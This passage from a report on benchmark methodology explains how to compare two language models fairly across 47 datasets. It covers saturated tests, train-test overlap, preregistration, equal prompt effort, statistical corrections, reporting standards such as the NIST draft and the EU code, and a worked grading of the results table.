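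However, correcting a benchmark sometimes changes the rankings. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which models turn questions into database queries, where corrections changed the order of the methods. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing tasks flagged by an automatic audit changed the rankings on five agent benchmarks and raised scores by 10.5% on average. Some of that rise may not be due to faults in the tasks, because removing tasks that most models fail raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty.

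### Saturated tests

A test can be free of errors and still fail to show which model is better. *Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?* (Xiao, Fu et al., 2022) compared four text classifiers on DBpedia, a popular dataset. All four scored between 98.75% and 99.27%, although one, BERT, was clearly stronger on harder datasets. Less popular datasets separated the four much better.

Esposito and Zhang describe the process with a formula for how well an item separates the leading models:

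$$d_j = \phi(\theta_j - c)(1 - z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the leading models, and $z_j$ is how far the item has leaked or become a training target. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches ability, so an item loses its value as models improve, even if it never leaks.

This can now happen within months. The repaired version of Terminal-Bench, 2.1, came out in May 2026. According to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the three best results on 1 October were 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8%, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. The test has 89 tasks, so each is worth about 1.1 percentage points, more than the gap between the top two results. Version 4.0 drops tasks that every model in the latest generation solved in all five attempts.

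On a saturated dataset, chance largely decides which model wins, but the tally still counts a full win. Suppose ten of the 47 datasets are saturated and A won about the same share of those as of the rest. Without them, the tally is 24 to 13, and the sign test gives a p-value of 0.10 if the remaining datasets are independent. If the datasets' results instead have a correlation of 0.1, removing the ten lowers the effective number of independent datasets only from 8.4 to 8.0, because correlated datasets each add little new information.

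### What would settle how many abilities a wide suite measures

Studies disagree about the number of factors partly because they cover different models and tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that found only one. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the first used 29 models and 27 tasks, and the second 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

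A better study would run several dozen models of similar strength on every test in a wide suite, with the same harness. Researchers could then get a usable estimate of $r$ by pairing models with nearly equal overall ability and counting how often the same model scores higher on both of two datasets.

They would have to run each test several times, because noise can look like a separate ability. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares 12 benchmarks and finds that one of them, BLINK, ranks models least like the others. BLINK may measure something distinctive, or its scores may just be less reliable. If two tests have a true correlation of $\rho_{12}$ and reliabilities of $R_1$ and $R_2$ (the share of the variation in each that isn't noise), the observed correlation is

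$$r_{12} = \rho_{12}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Because of noise, two tests of exactly the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.7, would show a correlation of only 0.7. By running each model several times, researchers can estimate how much of this noise comes from variation in the model's answers and correct for that part.

Correlations can't show why scores rise together. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, from a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once. Either would produce a strong first factor. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated test of something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor, but admits that outsiders can't know what is unusual for a model without seeing its training data.

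A developer could test this more directly by giving copies of one model extra training in a single area, such as coding, and running the whole suite again. If scores on law and vision tests rose along with the coding scores, the deep explanation would gain support. If only the coding scores rose, the coding tests would form a separate group, and a developer could win all of them through one improvement.

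## How to run and report a comparison across many datasets

Most of the problems described so far are easier to prevent than to correct afterwards. If A's developer could start the comparison with B again, it could avoid many of them in eight steps:

| Step | Approximate cost for 47 datasets |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | A few hours |
| 2. Fix the datasets and the analysis in advance | A few days |
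| 3. Check the training data for test items | One pass through A's data, and a few days to review the matches |
| 4. Settle the prompts on separate items | 940 trial answers per model for each round of changes |
| 5. Give the rival equal effort | The same amount of work on B's prompts and settings |
| 6. Run everything and publish every answer | About $4,700 for five runs of both models |
| 7. Correct for the number of tests | A few minutes |
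| 8. Recheck a sample on fresh items | About 1,000 hours of work |

These rough estimates assume datasets of 500 items each, answers averaging 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, and half an hour to write and check each new item. Agent tests cost far more.

### Before the main run

A testable claim names the two model versions and their settings, the kind of task, and the result that would count against it. "A is better than B" is too vague. A's developer could instead claim that A, with its default settings, beats B on most public text-only benchmarks of reasoning, coding and general knowledge.

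The developer should then publish a dated plan before it sees any scores, a practice called preregistration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union, goes further. It recommends that evaluators draft and approve both the experiments and the report's outline before they start work with the model. The plan should name one overall test and say how to handle ties, near-copies and faulty datasets.

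A rule for choosing datasets is better than a list, because readers can check whether the developer followed it. For example, a developer could take every text-only benchmark that at least five developers reported in the past year. In their test of Jev, Deußer and colleagues left out BIG-bench tasks tagged as mathematics, code or games, following advice from Jev's own developer to leave arithmetic to ordinary software. Leaving out these tasks probably favoured Jev, but readers can allow for that because they stated the rule.

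#### Checking for overlap

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to publish an overlap figure for each test set and explain how they calculated it. *K2-Horizon* did roughly this with a modified version of a search tool from the Allen Institute for AI. A single figure for the whole collection would have hidden that MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches removed, while the science test GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME mathematics exams had none.

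A's developer can't search B's training data, but it can support its own claim by checking only its own data, provided that the search covers paraphrases and the developer didn't train A for the tests' formats. If A had no exposure to a test, $e_A$ is zero, and any leak to B can only raise B's score, which would make A's measured lead too small.

#### Settling the prompts

Developers should choose prompts and settings using items that don't count towards the reported score. Otherwise, they may keep whichever prompt happened to suit the test. The International Network considers tuning on scored items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five items for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score.

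With that split, only 125 of a dataset's 500 items would count here, and the standard error of the gap between A and B would rise from 2.3 points to 4.5. The International Network adds that the number of tuning items matters more than the percentage, so a small separate set can be enough. Deußer and colleagues tried each template on 20 examples from a training or validation split, which left the whole evaluation split for the result. Small trials can also catch mistakes in the template. In an early version, Deußer and colleagues had numbered the answer options, and option 36 happened to be the answer to a question about the element with atomic number 36.

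#### Equal effort

The International Network advises evaluators always to grade answers by the same rules, but to let prompts differ when they want to measure each model's best performance. In that case, A's developer should put equal effort into both models by giving them the same number of prompt revisions, attempts and reasoning tokens, and should record what it tried.

A's developer should also check that it is testing a working copy of B. Companies that host a model may run it at lower numerical precision or with a shorter context limit, sometimes without making this obvious. The International Network suggests comparing results from a small trial with published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. A's developer could also invite B's developer to review the setup. The main drawback would be a delay.

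### The run and the report

The developer should publish every result in the plan, including the failures, together with the model's answer to each question. Other people can then run paired tests, remove faulty or leaked items and try a different scoring rule. They also need the exact model version, prompts and settings to repeat the test.

Deußer and colleagues published all the responses from the three models they compared, and code that rebuilds their tables without new requests. Testing Jev took 346,009 requests, five and a quarter hours and less than $10. Jev is unusually cheap to test because it writes no text. Storing the responses costs little even for ordinary models, since five runs of A and B on the 47 datasets would produce about two gigabytes of text.

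The statistics take little effort once those answers are available. Chandrahas's free program *evalci* reads a table of item-by-item results and returns a paired test, a confidence interval and, for claims about named datasets, Holm's correction.

Rechecking on fresh items takes by far the most work. GSM1k kept 57% of the problems drafted for it. At that rate, 500 new items for each of 12 randomly chosen datasets would require about 10,500 drafts and more than 5,000 hours. With 100 new items per dataset, the work falls to about 1,000 hours, but the standard error of the average difference between A's drop and B's rises from 0.9 points to 1.6. The smaller check could detect extra inflation of four or five points in A's scores, but would often miss extra inflation of two points.

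Benchmark makers could save developers most of this work by holding some items back from the start. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends this and suggests that independent bodies keep the hidden items. A model's score on the hidden items would serve as a control for its score on the public ones. ISED warns that a small hidden portion may not be enough, because developers can use the released items to generate similar training data.

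### How many developers report overlap

Zhang and colleagues surveyed the flagship models of 30 developers, counting only results released before September 2024. A developer passed if its training data were public, or if it reported overlap with its tests in meaningful detail and clearly described its method.

Nine of the 30 developers passed, four because they had released their training data and five because they had published an analysis: OpenAI for GPT-4, Meta for Llama 3.1, Alibaba for Qwen2, Writer for Palmyra and Apple for Apple Intelligence. Google didn't pass because it had given too little detail about its method for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other 20, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Microsoft and xAI, had published no analysis for the models in the survey. The test was easy to pass, because the researchers didn't judge the quality of a developer's search.

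They then contacted the developers that had failed and obtained new information about three more models. Asking developers directly therefore had some effect, which no one has shown for most of the measures that followed.

No one seems to have repeated the survey, so it's unclear whether the share has risen. The report on K2-Horizon would easily pass, but it comes from a team committed to publishing everything.

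The best recent evidence on reporting in general comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which combined public records covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. It found that 96.5% of results were missing at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the limit on output length. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, outsiders provided an average of 16.6% of these settings and developers provided 0.0%.

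A field may be blank even though the developer published the information. Many of the records come from leaderboards, and software may have missed details that appear elsewhere, such as in a long technical report. The same caution applies to the preregistration field, which was blank in every record. But a reader who wants to compare hundreds of results will be working from records like these.

### What is required and what is advised

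Almost everything in the eight steps is advice. The nearest thing to a requirement is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate three things:

- internal validity, meaning that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it
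- external validity, meaning that the result carries over to real conditions
- reproducibility

That chapter is about evaluating serious risks from the most capable models. It doesn't require a developer to register a marketing comparison, publish item-level answers or correct for running 47 tests.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. It covers practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the International Network was still linking to the draft in July.

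In comments on the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of evaluation, arguing that accuracy alone isn't enough. The same applies to the 47 datasets, since a buyer may prefer a model that gives the right answer every time to one with a slightly higher average score.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, which applies statistical models to benchmark scores, using 22 leading language models on three benchmarks as an illustration. NIST reports that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the agency's newest evaluation guidance on 24 November. This guidance is also a draft for comment, and it covers uplift, or how much AI improves people's performance at a task, so it has little bearing on comparisons like the one between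 A and B.

Researchers have also produced voluntary checklists. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) gives eight recommendations for benchmark designers and users, including preparing for contamination, comparing models with statistical methods and analysing errors.

#### Shared formats

A shared format makes it easier to follow this advice. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for evaluation results and a public collection of these records. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, each record shows who ran the test, the model and settings they used, and how to interpret the score. Evaluators can add the answer to each question, and a converter translates results from three popular test programs into this format.

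The format allows blank fields in order to encourage contributions, so a valid record can still lack the settings a reader needs. OpenEval instead organizes its collection by individual test item, which is useful for running paired tests and looking for faulty questions.

Every Eval Ever launched in February 2026, the same month the model-sharing site Hugging Face began collecting community results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on a model's page with a link to the full record. This puts the details where people choosing a model will see them.

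So far there is little sign that standards or formats have changed what developers report. Reuel and colleagues note that few people have adopted forms that evaluators must fill in by hand, so their system collects information automatically. Their figures date from only a few months after Every Eval Ever and the NIST draft appeared, and they have no earlier figures for comparison. Repeating the count and the survey of 30 developers in 2027 would be a fair test of whether reporting has changed.

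### Can anyone check what a developer discloses?

A supporter of the distrust view could accept all eight steps and still object that readers have to trust the developer to have followed most of them. For example, a developer can test A privately on 100 datasets, then register 47 on which A does well.

The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about published analyses. It gave OpenAI a pass for GPT-4, yet Zhang and colleagues recount that OpenAI had denied contamination on a set of CodeForces problems. Someone later found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder, but the result is hard to explain if the test was uncontaminated.

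Detailed standards can make this worse by giving developers a fixed target. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. For example, if a standard required a search for 13 matching words, a developer could comply even if its training data were full of paraphrased test questions.

Supporters of repair can reply that outside evaluators solve some of these problems. An evaluator who registers a plan before getting access to a model can't have chosen the datasets by looking at its scores. Evaluators can also use questions that developers have never seen. NIST is starting to do this with its AI Technology Evaluation, which will grade models on exclusive data, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* says the program will begin with models that handle both images and text, so it won't soon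 replace a table of 47 text benchmarks.

Outside evaluation has its own limits. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that major AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, but raises the question of how to make the results useful. Even with access to a model, an evaluator cannot rule out a leak, because a developer could train the model not to reveal what it has memorised, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

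Independent checks of a result are also rare. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. In 94 of the 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Differences in settings or ordinary noise could explain many of these gaps, but the gaps are large enough to reverse most of the leads that developers advertise.

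Item-level data let outsiders check results by rerunning only a sample of the items. Suppose a developer published answers for 23,500 items and had altered 5% of them. An outsider who reran 100 random items would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one altered answer. An unusual number of mismatches would justify a larger check, but a single mismatch isn't proof of cheating, because models often answer differently from one run to the next.

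Publishing the full answers to a private dataset can reveal its questions. The developer could instead release each item's number and whether the model answered it correctly, which is enough for a paired test. An auditor could check the full answers in confidence.

None of these measures verifies a search of secret training data. A developer would have to let an independent auditor run the search.

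### Grading the 47 rows

A reader can use what the developer discloses to give each row of a results table one of three grades:

- **Evidence of ability.** Neither model could have trained on the items, the test is sound, and the developer fixed the settings in advance. The scores mean roughly what they appear to mean, within their margins of error.
- **Evidence for comparison only.** The scores may be too high, but any inflation is about equal or works against the model that the developer is promoting.
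- **Not usable.** Inflation may favour the promoted model, the settings were unequal, or the test can't separate the models.

The reader should set the rules for these grades before looking at which model won each row. Otherwise they may be tempted to find faults only in the results that look wrong.

To fill in the grades for A and B, assume that three of the 47 datasets are private and that four public ones appeared after both models had finished training. Assume also that A's developer searched its data for exact copies and paraphrases, avoided training aimed at the tests, and otherwise followed the procedure except where the table shows a problem. The 31 wins might then divide like this:

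| Situation | Datasets | A wins | B wins | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, or newer than both models | 7 | 4 | 3 | Evidence of ability |
| Public, with no test items in A's data | 22 | 14 | 8 | Comparison only |
| Public, with test items in A's data | 6 | 5 | 1 | Not usable |
| Both models score above 97% | 8 | 5 | 3 | Not usable |
| A had more attempts than B | 4 | 3 | 1 | Not usable |

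A leads 18 to 11 on the 29 usable rows. If the datasets are independent, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.26, so the lead could easily be luck. The p-value is this high mostly because there are fewer rows. If A had won the 18 unusable rows at the same rate as it won all 47, it would lead 19 to 10 on the rest, and p would still be 0.14.

The developer could cheaply make ten of the unusable rows usable. It could rerun B on the four datasets with unequal attempts, at about $40 per run, and use the published answers to rescore both models on the other six without the leaked items. If A kept all eight of its wins in those ten rows, it would lead 26 to 13 (p = 0.053). If the ten rows split evenly, it would lead 23 to 16 (p = 0.34).

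These grades depend heavily on the search of A's training data. A reader who doesn't trust the search would move the 22 "comparison only" rows to "not usable". Without any rescued rows, that leaves seven datasets, of which A won four and B won three.
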